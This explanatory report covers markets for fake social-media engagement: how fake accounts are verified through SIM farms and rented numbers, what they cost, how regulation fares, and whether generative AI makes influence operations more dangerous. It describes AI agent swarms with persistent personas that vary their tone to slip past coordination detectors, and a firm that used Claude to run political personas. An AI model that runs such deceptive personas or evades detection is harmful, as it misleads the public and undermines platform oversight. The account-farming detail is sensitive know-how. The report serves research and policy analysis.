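# Markets for fake engagement and what they imply for AI-generated influence operations

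## What fake engagement is, and the argument that AI makes it dangerous

Engagement means the user actions that social media platforms record: views, likes, shares, comments, follows and watch time. Platforms display many of these counts. Fake engagement is produced to raise a count, not out of interest in the content. An international trade sells it for cents, using fake accounts created in bulk. A fake account misrepresents who controls it, whether software or a paid person runs it. Ten invented aliases run by one real person are therefore fake accounts, but an openly labelled bot that posts weather warnings is not.

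Some buyers only want to look popular. Others run influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway a public while hiding who is behind them. In *The Breakout Scale*, the disinformation researcher Nimmo (2020) similarly counts an effort to influence public debate or political decisions as an influence operation if it relies at least partly on hidden activity.

### Two audiences for one number

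A person who sees 40,000 likes on a post may take them as a sign that many others approve of it. The likes also feed into the platform's recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees and usually learns from past engagement. An earlier wording of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy addressed both effects by banning networks built to "deceive Meta and its users about the popularity of content". Meta's *Inauthentic sharing* rule addresses only the effect on the recommender system, by reducing the reach of pages that artificially boost views or engagement to gain distribution.

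*Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues, 2022) explains the incentive to fake engagement. Platforms treat popularity as a proxy for quality, so their ranking algorithms favour popular items, and a higher engagement count can increase an item's exposure. In 30 days of Twitter's deletion notices from 2021, the researchers found networks of accounts that repeatedly liked and unliked the same posts. A withdrawn like no longer appears in the public count, so human readers were probably not the target.

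A fake like meant to influence readers has to stay in the count while they are looking. One meant to influence a ranking system may not need to last as long, because the system may already have acted on it by the time the platform removes it. Fake subscribers may also appear in a public count before they are caught. YouTube's *Fake engagement policy* explains that subscriber counts on a channel's page update at once, while the owner's statistics run about 48 hours behind to leave time for spam checks.

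### Hard cases

When a worker is paid to watch a video to the end, the view is fake engagement because the worker watched for money rather than out of interest. This is true even though the viewer is human, the watch time is real and the account may be the worker's own. YouTube also judges engagement by motive. It considers engagement legitimate when a person's primary intent is to interact authentically with the content, and illegitimate when its sole purpose is financial gain. These criteria don't clearly classify a worker who takes the money and also enjoys the video, and click logs can't reveal the worker's motives.

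American law defines fake engagement differently. The Federal Trade Commission's rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), covers indicators of influence that come from bots, invented people or hijacked accounts, or that otherwise do not reflect a real person's activities or opinions. A consumer organisation asked the Commission to include paid engagement from real accounts. The Commission declined, saying that such engagement is not always deceptive and was outside the rule's scope. It also limited the rule to commercial purposes, which excludes much of what an influence operation would want to buy.

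Some users trade likes instead of buying them. YouTube's *Spam Policy* lists "sub-for-sub" schemes, in which two creators agree to subscribe to each other, as engagement manipulation, although creators may freely ask their viewers for a like. The traded engagement is fake because it is given in return for a favour. Every account involved can be genuine. Torres-Lugo and colleagues point to earlier research on ordinary Twitter users who colluded to retweet one another. Friends who like each other's holiday photographs are a harder case, but interest in the person presumably counts as interest, at least if they don't expect likes in return.

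Buying an advertisement is not buying fake engagement, because the advertiser pays for display and the people who click "like" do so because they want to. The Commission similarly treats new followers as real if they follow an account because an influencer urged them to. But sellers can make fake engagement look like a promotional campaign, so a customer may pay for promotion and receive bots. For that reason, the Commission limited liability to those who knew or should have known that the engagement was fake. An advertisement can also display a false engagement count, and Meta's *Inauthentic behavior* standard for advertisers forbids using inauthentic accounts to deceive people about the popularity of an advertiser's content.

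The definition doesn't require payment, so a hobbyist who uses fifty automated accounts to like their own songs has produced fake engagement. A program that opens web pages to index them may also raise a view count, but nobody intended it to, so the extra views are closer to measurement error. Both would do equal harm to a recommender system trained on the inflated counts.

Finally, a real supporter may share what a campaign tells them to share. If they agree with the message and use one account, the engagement is genuine, however closely the campaign scripted it. From outside it can look just like a bot network, with hundreds of accounts posting the same thing within the hour. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes separating malicious coordination from real grassroots activity, which often comes in bursts, as a challenge. Sincere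 supporters may also be following a dishonest organiser. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran accounts posing as Americans, secretly called two opposing rallies in Houston as part of an influence operation, and real people turned up.

### False content and coordinated inauthentic behaviour

People often confuse fake engagement with false stories and with what Meta calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Meta summarises this behaviour as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at its centre. The company's full policy is now broader and no longer mentions public debate. It covers operations that have false identities at their core and use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic, regardless of content.

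False content can spread without bought likes. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who traced eleven false stories about the extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 invented the stories and gave them to influencers, and real users then repeated them. Each story accounted for, on average, about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared.

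Coordinated deception can also use true content. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes probably fake accounts on X that complained about data centres and electricity prices and linked to legitimate news stories on the subject. Hardly anyone reacted. A restaurant that buys 5,000 followers also has fake engagement, but its photographs show its real food and it isn't trying to influence public debate.

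### The Breakout Scale

Investigators need a way to compare influence operations that does not depend on numbers an operator can buy. Nimmo's example of a misleading figure is the 126 million Americans who could have seen the Internet Research Agency's posts on Facebook. That figure left out other platforms and did not account for amplification by fake accounts. In 2020 he proposed a scale that tracks how far a message travels from the community where the operator planted it. A "breakout" happens when the message spreads organically into a new community.

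| Category | What places an operation there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays on one platform, in the community where it began | A Polish campaign on Twitter in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and fell to zero within a couple of hours |
| Two | It breaks out on a single platform, or it runs on several platforms and breaks out on none | The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon had hundreds of accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own members reacted to its posts |
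| Three | It breaks out on several platforms but does not reach the mainstream media | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories, before the press covered them |
| Four | Mainstream media report or reproduce its content | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake website run by an Iranian operation |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat its message | In 2016 Donald Trump repeated a claim about Google and Hillary Clinton that the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted |
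| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | Russian military intelligence leaked Democratic Party emails in 2016, and the party's chair resigned |

Bought likes cannot move an operation up this scale by themselves, as Spamouflage Dragon illustrates. They have to draw in real people.

The categories measure potential impact. Nimmo places the Houston rallies in Category Six because the invitation to one of them encouraged people to bring firearms, although fewer than a dozen protesters came, against some 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt. Operations can also move up and down the scale. The Internet Research Agency had little breakout in 2014, reached the top of the scale in late 2016 and was back on a single platform, with limited breakout, by October 2019. A more recent criticism concerns operations that never seek a wide audience. *Towards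 A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses a 2025 case in which a firm used Anthropic's model Claude to run political personas for clients. Those personas built relationships inside communities, and a scale based on breakouts captures little of that activity.

### The argument that AI makes fake engagement dangerous

The case for alarm has five premises.

1. Fake accounts are cheap.
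2. Engagement bought with them is cheap, and it lasts long enough to be useful.
3. Detection by platforms does not restore the cost.
4. Generative models remove most of the cost that remained, that of credible content and of the upkeep of accounts.
5. Inflated engagement changes what people believe, or what recommender systems show them.

If all five hold, small actors can manipulate opinion at scale.

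Only premise 4 is about AI. If the other four were already true ten years ago, any government that could afford to hire many writers could have manipulated opinion at scale, and AI only extends that ability to people who can't afford to hire them. The word "small" in the conclusion therefore depends on premise 4. Premise 5 has a branch for each audience of a false number, and the argument still works if one branch fails. The recommender branch needs an additional step, however, because seeing a post more often doesn't necessarily change a person's mind.

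Schroeder and colleagues make the argument forcefully. They write that older operations used repetition and rigid scripts to inflate engagement so that algorithms would make posts more visible. They expect "swarms" of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Each agent would keep a persistent identity and a memory, vary its tone and adapt to the responses it got. Detectors mostly look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, so varied agents would be harder to detect. The agents could also like one another's posts to create a false appearance of consensus, which influences people more than evidence does. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate content.

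The savings in premise 4 depend on how much of the operation is automated. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes true swarms from coordinated synthetic personas, which post varied material but still take most of their direction from human operators. An operation that uses such personas saves on writers but still has to pay supervisors. One can also accept premise 4 without going further. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) grants that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but leaves open whether they influence public opinion.

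### The rival argument

Sceptics start from the same low prices. Researchers were studying the sale of Facebook likes in 2014 and of Twitter followers in 2015, so fake popularity has been plentiful for more than a decade. If supply had been the constraint, the sceptics argue, mass manipulation should have arrived long ago. Most exposed operations drew little real attention. The sceptics conclude that the constraint is a shortage of people who want the message, which cheaper production does not fix.

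Simon and Altay (2025) apply this reasoning to elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that the large effects many people predicted from generative AI in 2024 did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examines every case WIRED had collected from that year's elections. Half the cases involved no deception, and the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. Both works rely on evidence from 2024, when AI models were far weaker. They also deal more with content than with bought likes, so they challenge premise 4 but barely address the recommender branch of premise 5.

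During the Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Sceptics see this as a sign of weak demand, while Schroeder and colleagues attribute it to the limits of human labour, which they say AI can lift.

Not all of these operations have failed. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI had rated two operations at 4 and 5 out of 6, its first high ratings. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how they used fake journalists and a think tank. This is evidence for the value of credible personas, but not much evidence about inflated counts.

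### What evidence would separate them

The natural way to test whether fake engagement has influence is to compare what happens with what would have happened without it. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that only this kind of comparison measures influence rigorously, and that platform metrics are useful only as steps towards it. The obvious experiment is to take similar posts, buy likes for a randomly chosen half, and see whether real views, recommendations or changes in opinion follow. The boosted posts should gain a real audience beyond the bought likes if the alarm is justified, but not if the sceptics are right.

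Trends over time offer another test. As models make content cheaper, the first argument predicts that more small operators will reach Category Three and above, while the rival predicts more operations that still stay in the low categories. Exposed cases are a biased sample, since a successful operation may be one that nobody noticed. AI companies' records help somewhat, because a company can spot an operator using its model before the operation has an audience. But OpenAI notes that China's "cyber special operations" favour open-weight models run locally, and American companies have no record of that use.

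Warren and Linvill's method measures real attention without relying on likes. They counted the share of posts about Zelenskyy that used a word associated with the story, such as "yacht". That share was practically zero before the story appeared, so any later rise can be attributed to the story. The method captures what people talked about but not what they believed. In the interview with Jackson and Hendrix, Linvill says he thinks the operators want people to talk, because policymakers may mistake the talk for public opinion. If so, an operation could succeed without changing any voter's mind, and it would look like a failure in an experiment that measured only beliefs.

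## Fake accounts: how they are made and what sets their price

Fake accounts are cheap on most large social networks, where verifying a new account by phone costs around ten US cents. Verification costs more for messaging apps, at about a dollar, and for accounts that need a phone number from a country with strict rules on SIM cards.

### From phone number to sale

Most platforms require SMS verification to open an account. They text a code to a phone number, and the applicant enters it to show that a person with a working phone is registering. Anyone who wants a thousand accounts therefore needs access to many numbers, and an industry has grown up to rent them out.

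Some suppliers run SIM farms, racks of equipment holding many SIM cards that receive codes in bulk. Others use virtual numbers, which communications companies sell to businesses by the thousand. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that virtual numbers are cheap, but that their metadata often identifies the company behind them and many platforms have learned to block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary mobile operator is much harder to tell from a normal customer's.

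Some websites also offer disposable phone numbers and display the incoming texts for anyone to read. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of these numbers, found that people mostly used them to get around verification. The number of messages connected with creating fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. Some of the websites' operators seemed to have strong ties to underground markets that sell phone-verified accounts.

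A customer usually rents a number for one registration, and the supplier passes on the verification code. The supplier can then rent out the same number for another platform. Anton Dek, who studies the market at Cambridge, says one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Suppliers recover the cost of the card by renting its number for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, and the rest of the income is profit. Daily Baltic's *Latvian police seize 150 devices in SIM-card scheme probe* (2026) reports that officers in Riga found about 4,450 active SIM cards in the devices. If each card served only 100 platforms, they could have verified 445,000 accounts.

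Some new accounts are used immediately. Sellers "farm" others by hand, building up a history so that they look less new. Small vendors also resell accounts that other people made, while large ones take bulk orders and offer customer support. The buyer of a finished account may be several transactions away from the owner of the SIM card.

### The Cambridge index

The most systematic price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues presented in *Science* in December 2025. The index tracks the price and stock of SMS verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries and territories.

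The researchers identified 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. The largest had drawn 16.3 million visits in three months of 2023. COTSI's *Methodology* says that, to be chosen from these ten, a vendor had to make its prices and stock freely available to the researchers' software, preferably without a login, and its verifications had to be comparable in quality to those of the others. The *Methodology* lists five vendors in the index, while the University of Cambridge describes four in use at any one time, with others in reserve. The index weights each price by the number of verifications in stock, so a large stock of cheap codes pulls the average down.

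Between July 2024 and July 2025, verifying a fake account cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese phone number and $3.24 with an Australian one. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives a figure of $2.54 for Turkey. The average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Among platforms, verification was cheapest for Meta, Grindr and Shopify, at $0.08, compared with $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

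The choice of vendors probably makes the market look somewhat cheaper than it is. The researchers left out the second-largest vendor partly because it charged more, and they suspected one vendor they included of selling virtual numbers, which fail more often. When they tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. If a code costs ten cents and the buyer also pays for failures, a working account costs 48 cents with the first provider, which is still a small amount, and 11 cents with the second. The Jerusalem Post quoted Samuel Woolley of the University of Pittsburgh, who reviewed the paper, as calling the method sound.

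The market has changed since the data were collected. A new Russian law banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but they still sold other countries' numbers from Russia. One of the index's four vendors closed in late December 2025, according to a blog post by a competitor, who could not establish why.

### How an account can cost less than its verification

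A finished fake account can cost less than the verification needed to create one. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga known as StratCom, regularly buys fake engagement to test platforms' defences. For the 2025 round, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports average prices for fake accounts across three markets. An Instagram account cost 0.8 euro cents and an X account 1.3, while the Cambridge average for verification alone was ten US cents on each platform.

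The gap exists partly because the Cambridge average includes expensive countries, while a seller can use the cheapest. Sellers can also verify several accounts on the same platform with one number. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this saves. Suppose a phone number costs *K* and can support *m* accounts, and each account has other costs of *c*. Giving each of *g* accounts its own number costs *g*(*K* + *c*). If the accounts share numbers, the cost is *K* × (*g*/*m*, rounded up) + *gc*.

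If a phone number costs ten cents and each account has one cent of other costs, a thousand accounts cost $110 with a separate number for each, but $30 if five accounts share each number. An estimate that assumes one number per account would then be 3.7 times too high. The estimate can never be too high by more than a factor of *m*, the number of accounts per phone number, because sharing divides only the price of the number by *m* and leaves the other costs unchanged. Using published phone-verification prices, Maleki and colleagues found that per-account estimates were 1.6 to 4.3 times too high. They also cite an earlier study of Google accounts, which found that 58% of abusive accounts used phone numbers that each supported five or more accounts.

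Using one phone number for several accounts lowers a seller's costs only when a fully used number is cheaper per account than the cheapest single-use number. If a single-use number costs one cent, for example, a seller has no reason to spread a ten-cent number over five accounts at two cents each.

### When a price measures a platform's defences

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret high account prices partly as a sign that a platform works harder to block fake accounts. This reasoning is sound when suppliers can easily produce more accounts, because competition then pushes the price down towards the cost of making one more, which depends on the platform. If a platform begins to reject half of all registrations, sellers need twice as many attempts for each account they can sell. Roozenbeek explains the high prices for messaging apps in a similar way. An American phone number cost about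 $3 for WhatsApp and eight cents for X. He called X "quite lax compared to others".

Prices reflect demand when suppliers can't quickly produce more, for example when many customers want phone numbers from one small country in the same month. Buyers also pay less for an account they expect to lose within weeks, so accounts may be cheap on a platform that is good at detecting fakes after registration.

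In StratCom's experiment, researchers also tried to open accounts themselves, registering four by hand on each of seven platforms. Facebook blocked the new accounts, YouTube asked for additional phone verification and TikTok temporarily restricted registration on mobile phones. Bluesky presented no obstacle. The researchers then tried to automate registration and got different results.

| Platform | Average verification price, COTSI | Average account price, StratCom | StratCom's attempt to automate registration |
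|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | – | 71.5 euro cents | Failed, because registration requires the mobile app |
| Bluesky | – | 11.6 euro cents | Platform suspended the accounts immediately |
| Facebook | $0.08 | 8.6 euro cents | Platform suspended the accounts immediately |
| TikTok | $0.11 | 7.2 euro cents | Succeeded with little resistance |
| YouTube | – | 6.7 euro cents | Succeeded with little resistance |
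| X | $0.10 | 1.3 euro cents | Succeeded, but with extra steps such as puzzles meant to stop software |
| Instagram | $0.10 | 0.8 euro cents | Succeeded, but with extra steps such as puzzles meant to stop software |

The three platforms where automation failed had the three most expensive accounts, as the theory predicts. Bluesky, for example, let people sign up easily but blocked the software that bulk sellers depend on. Among the other four platforms, the order is reversed. X and Instagram put up more resistance than TikTok and YouTube, yet their accounts cost a fifth as much or less. Plentiful supply may explain X's low price, since the Cambridge team found that X had one of the largest stocks of verifications for sale.

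VKontakte, a Russian social network, is also hard to interpret. Its account price rose more than any other platform's between 2024 and 2025, and the Russian ban on third-party registration may have contributed. But the cheapest verification for VKontakte became cheaper over the same period, so the rise must have come from something else in the process. Seven platforms and a single round of tests are too little evidence to determine how much of a price is due to defences. Prices are more informative when one platform changes its checks and its account price then changes while its rivals' prices don't.

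### Prices before elections

The Cambridge team looked for signs of political demand by tracking prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. The price of verifying an account with a phone number from the voting country rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Prices for the other six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, showed no such rise.

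The researchers suspect that influence operations drive up the price of Telegram and WhatsApp accounts before elections. These accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator posing as a local voter needs a local number. On Facebook, most readers can't tell where an account was registered, so an operator can target an American election with Russian accounts. Demand for Facebook accounts before an election is therefore spread over every country that sells them, and barely moves the price in any one country. So stable Facebook prices are not evidence that influence operations avoided Facebook.

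The pattern rules out a general shortage or price rise of SIM cards in the voting country as the explanation. Suppliers use the same cards for all these platforms, so the price of Facebook verifications should have risen too. A cause specific to the two messaging apps would still fit the data. WhatsApp or Telegram might tighten their checks before a vote, which would raise suppliers' costs without any new demand. Governments can also interfere with one app at a time. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian telecom operators block new users from registering with Telegram and WhatsApp* (2025) relays a report that the Russian authorities had ordered operators to block sign-up texts and calls for those two apps, though some numbers still received them. This happened after the study's data ended, so it can't explain the study's result, but a similar event could produce a similar result.

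Demand could also rise for other reasons. Fraudsters use fake WhatsApp accounts heavily, and an election gives them new pretexts for contacting strangers. Ordinary people may want a second, anonymous account when political discussion becomes risky. Legitimate campaigns may want more accounts than an app normally allows.

If the election analysis weighted prices by stock, as the index does, the average could also rise without any vendor changing its price. For example, if vendors hold 900 codes at $0.50 and 100 at $2, the average is $0.65. If customers then buy 600 of the $0.50 codes, the average for the remaining stock is about $0.88, a rise of 35%. The average would also rise if a cheap vendor withdrew its codes for reasons unrelated to the election.

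Sales figures would help distinguish these explanations, because more demand should increase sales, while tighter checks should reduce them. The index records only price and stock, and stock can fall in either case. Platforms could learn more by tracing what accounts registered in those weeks went on to do. Influence operations are a plausible cause of some of the rise, but the data can't show how much. Dek notes that state operations are hard to see in this market because they often rely on their own infrastructure, though he suspects they outsource some of the work.

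Whatever its cause, the increase is too small to deter most buyers. At the global average price, 10,000 WhatsApp verifications would cost $10,200 normally and $11,730 after a 15% rise.

### Identity rules, bans and seizures

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. They argue that regulating SIM cards and enforcing identity checks would make fake accounts more expensive elsewhere (Min, 2025, *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*). But Russia and Indonesia also require identification to register a SIM card, and phone numbers from both countries were among the cheapest in the index. Enforcement and the price of SIM cards probably matter more than whether a rule exists.

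A case in India shows how identity checks can fail. Singh (2026), in *Ahmedabad Cyber Police bust ‘Boss Scam’ ring, exposing 4,500 SIM cards*, reports that police accused an agent for several mobile operators of misusing customers' biometric data to activate extra SIM cards in their names. Over about five years, he allegedly sold some 21,000 verification codes for shopping and gaming services at about 100 rupees (roughly a dollar) each, and 900 WhatsApp codes at about 250 rupees each. The checks may still have raised prices, since his codes cost several times as much as British ones.

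National rules also have limited reach. Japan's high prices make it expensive to pose as a Japanese WhatsApp user but do little to protect Japanese users of Instagram, where an operator can use accounts registered with British numbers. On platforms that don't show an account's origin, the cheapest countries effectively set the price for everyone. The Cambridge team suggests that platforms display each account's country, as X has begun to do, but adds that many vendors already sell ways around such labels.

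The United Kingdom has instead targeted the equipment, by banning the possession or supply of SIM farms without a legitimate reason. The UK government's *Preventing the use of SIM farms for fraud* records that its 2023 consultation defined a SIM farm as a device that can make calls and send texts and holds more than four SIM cards at once. The Cambridge announcement dated the resulting law to April 2025, but the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* factsheets say the bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The ban was to start six months later, and *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) confirms that it was taking effect in early November. Courts in England and Wales can fine offenders any amount, while the fine in Scotland and Northern Ireland is £5,000.

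British verifications averaged ten cents before the ban, so the index can now be used as a fairly clean test of the ban's effect. That effect may be modest. The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi card SIM farms again* notes doubts about a ban when much of the fraudulent calling is thought to come from abroad. Suppliers can also use smaller devices, such as the Ahmedabad group's, which held four cards at a time and would have fallen outside the definition in the British consultation. *Mumbai Cyber Crime* (Apraj, 2026) describes the seizure of 669 SIM cards and 100 ordinary handsets from a group in Mumbai accused of supplying fake WhatsApp accounts to investment fraudsters overseas.

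In October 2025, Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced the largest police action so far. ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* reports that the network offered phone numbers from more than 80 countries and let SIM card owners earn money by receiving verification codes for strangers. Its customers used the accounts for investment scams, extortion and other crimes. At ten cents each, 49 million verifications would bring in about $5 million. That is a lot of revenue for a supplier, but very little for buyers to pay for the ability to create 49 million accounts. The prices StratCom collected that same autumn had risen on every platform since 2024 but were still low. The network's closure may have contributed to the rise, although one annual comparison can't separate its effect from that of other changes.

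Most of these cases concern fraud, and few involve influence operations. But fraudsters and propagandists buy the same product, so measures against fraud also raise costs for propagandists.

### The cost to people who need anonymity

Some people rent numbers for legitimate reasons. One vendor in the Cambridge study told reporters that it operated legally and that its customers included software testers, marketers and people protecting their personal data. Others use rented numbers to bypass censorship or carry out investigations, although Roozenbeek says the companies don't exist for that purpose. In *Europol dismantles SIM box operation renting numbers for cybercrime*, a discussion on a privacy forum, one participant welcomed the arrests but feared that governments would use such stories to justify ID checks for prepaid SIM cards.

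Rules that tie SIM cards to real names are much harder on dissidents than on fraudsters. A fraudster can pay a few dollars more or bribe a shop assistant, and loses little if the authorities discover one false registration, but a dissident whose real name is attached to a SIM card may go to prison. A government can also use control over verification to keep people off a messaging service altogether, as the reported blocking of sign-up texts in Russia shows. Britain's approach is gentler on dissidents, because they can still buy a single SIM card anonymously. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives police and the public guidance on legitimate uses of devices that hold several cards.

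Maleki and colleagues point out that making phone numbers more expensive adds more to the price of each account for honest users than for attackers. If the price of a number rises by a dollar, an honest user with one account pays the whole dollar, while an attacker who puts five accounts on each number pays 20 cents per account. The researchers find that a platform can instead limit how many accounts share a number. A low enough limit removes the attacker's saving without raising the price for someone with a single account. It would still inconvenience families who share a phone, and it would not stop a supplier from using one SIM card on hundreds of different platforms.

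## Bought engagement: sellers, prices and how much survives

Bought engagement costs very little, and on most platforms most of it remains a month later. The best evidence comes from StratCom's test purchases, which began in 2019. In autumn 2025, X removed more than half of StratCom's purchased engagement within four weeks, while Bluesky removed none. Premise 2 therefore holds for small orders but is less certain for large ones, which StratCom did not test.

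### How the trade works

Many buyers order through a panel, a website that sells engagement on many platforms by the unit. The customer submits a link to a post, chooses a quantity and pays in advance. Panels often have no fake accounts of their own and pass the order to a supplier, who may pass it on again. *An analysis of fake social media engagement services* (Nevado-Catalán, Pastrana and colleagues, 2022) tracked 58 panels every day from March to August 2020 and found 294 kinds of service for 59 platforms. Six panels sold Google review services with identical names and descriptions at different prices. Some panels also sold ready-made panels, with hosting and a website, to would-be resellers. Panels also close quickly. Most of the 343 panels on the study's starting list, which dated from 2018, disappeared before the study began or within its first few weeks.

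*Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022* (Bay and Fredheim, 2022) summarises Johan Lindquist's findings from 40 interviews with resellers in eleven countries. His interviewees knew of more than 300 suppliers of fake accounts. Bay and Fredheim think there are probably thousands of resellers, from highly automated firms to one person working in a coffee shop. They add that European sellers rely on Russian software companies, which hire contractors in Asia for manual work.

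Purchased engagement can come from fake accounts run in bulk by software, from click farms that use paid workers or racks of phones, or from real people's accounts. Some people let a service like posts from their account in exchange for likes on their own posts, and others do small paid tasks. Héder (2018), in *A black market for upvotes and likes*, recorded a year of public campaigns on a website for such tasks, starting in February 2016. Of the about 1.86 million tasks in the 7,426 campaigns, 89.7% served online promotion. One client offered 15 cents for a Facebook like and required workers to have 50 friends. With the website's 10% fee, 1,000 of these likes would have cost $165, compared with a median price of $4.32 on the panels in 2020. This is only one campaign, from a different year, but the gap suggests that likes from established accounts cost much more.

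Sellers of fake engagement operate openly. *Accountability Gaps in the Fake Follower Market* (Kalameyets, Owens and colleagues, conference paper, June 2026) examined 30,000 search results across 24 countries and found more than 2,000 shops, many of which used mainstream payment processors. *DarkGram* (Saha Roy, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2024) found 68 Telegram channels offering to inflate social media numbers, each with more than 10,000 subscribers. The median channel had 20,750 subscribers, but the median post had only about 330 views, so some of these sellers may have inflated their own subscriber counts.

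### Who buys it

Most buyers seem to have commercial motives. After its 2019 round, NATO StratCom COE estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement served commercial purposes. To find out who else was buying, the researchers looked at where else the accounts that filled their orders were active. Fredheim, Bay and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (2023) and found accounts promoting influencers and celebrities on every platform. Cryptocurrency projects and scams were the largest category of harmful content.

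The same accounts also promoted politicians. In 2019 they had engaged with 721 political pages and 52 official government pages, including those of two presidents. In 2022 they boosted two Colombian presidential candidates, a contender for the leadership of the British Conservative Party and five ministries in Azerbaijan. None of the accounts that researchers traced promoted content about the elections held in Italy, Latvia and Sweden during the 2022 test. In 2025 accounts on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok promoted content praising China's military. StratCom had not seen such content promoted across so many platforms before.

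This method identifies who benefited, but not who paid. Fake accounts may like pages at random to look normal, and a rival may buy obviously fake followers to embarrass a politician. Fredheim and colleagues acknowledge that the extra attention was "possibly unwelcome". However, SSRC's *Negotiating Authenticity in the Market for Fake Followers on Social Media* describes politicians on Twitter buying engagement as part of a wider effort to become visible. Political demand exists, but the accounts' other activity is a poor measure of its size.

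### From like farms to current prices

*Paying for Likes?* (De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues, 2014) was the first systematic test of this trade. The researchers created 13 empty Facebook pages with the description "This is not a real page, so please do not like it." They advertised five pages through Facebook and ordered 1,000 likes for each of the other eight from four like farms, businesses that sold likes. The farms charged $15 to $70 for 1,000 likes from anywhere in the world and $60 to $190 for 1,000 from Americans. They delivered about 4,500 of the 8,000 likes ordered. Two orders never arrived, and one farm filled an order for American likes mostly with accounts from Turkey.

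Three of the farms delivered their likes in bursts of about two hours. The most expensive farm, which charged 31 cents per like compared with 1.5 cents at the cheapest, spread its likes over 15 days and used accounts with many friends. Almost all the accounts survived, both at that farm and at the others. A month later, Facebook had closed only one of the expensive farm's 621 accounts and 73 of the accounts behind the other farms' roughly 3,800 likes.

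Facebook's own advertisements also attracted suspicious likes. Accounts that liked a page after seeing an advertisement had typically liked 600 to 1,000 pages, compared with 34 for a sample of ordinary users. De Cristofaro and colleagues found no direct evidence that these accounts belonged to like farms. The likes may still have come from farms that make their accounts click on advertisements to disguise their paid work.

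Prices today depend heavily on where the buyer shops. *Fake engagement* (2026), a study by the privacy software company Surfshark, collected prices from two retail shops in August 2026. The table compares these prices with the median prices that Nevado-Catalán and colleagues found on panels in 2020.

| Price per 1,000 | Panels, 2020 | Two retail shops, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Instagram $0.08, YouTube $2.10 | TikTok $1.40, YouTube $6.70 |
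| Likes | Instagram $1.43, Facebook $4.32, YouTube $9.00 | About $10 to $25 |
| Followers or subscribers | Instagram $4.62, YouTube $16.52 | $14 to $20, but $78 on YouTube |
| Shares | YouTube $1.89 | YouTube $17, X $27, Instagram and Facebook $37, TikTok $68 |
| Comments | Instagram $25, YouTube $42 | YouTube $93, Instagram $104, TikTok $140, Facebook $287 |

Retail shops add a margin and two shops are a tiny sample, so the higher prices in 2026 don't show that engagement has become more expensive. In 2025, StratCom could buy 156,000 views on X for €10, or about six euro cents per 1,000. Even at retail prices, a small business could buy 1,000 followers for the cost of a meal.

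Both surveys found that views were cheap and comments expensive. One piece of software can generate many views, and on some music services it doesn't need an account. A convincing comment needs text that fits the post. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues suggested that people were writing the more expensive comments, and asked whether AI models would replace these writers. If they have, the price of comments should have fallen relative to the price of likes.

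Panels also charge for features such as gradual delivery, accounts from a chosen country or a choice of male or female followers. Sellers acknowledge that platforms remove some of what they sell. Some listings give an expected "drop" rate, and others promise a "refill", which replaces lost engagement for a few weeks or months. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues bought nothing, so they couldn't check these promises. *Fake Likes, Real Risks* (Sergeeva, 2025) reported major gaps between what 881 shops serving the European Union promised and delivered.

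### StratCom's 2025 experiment

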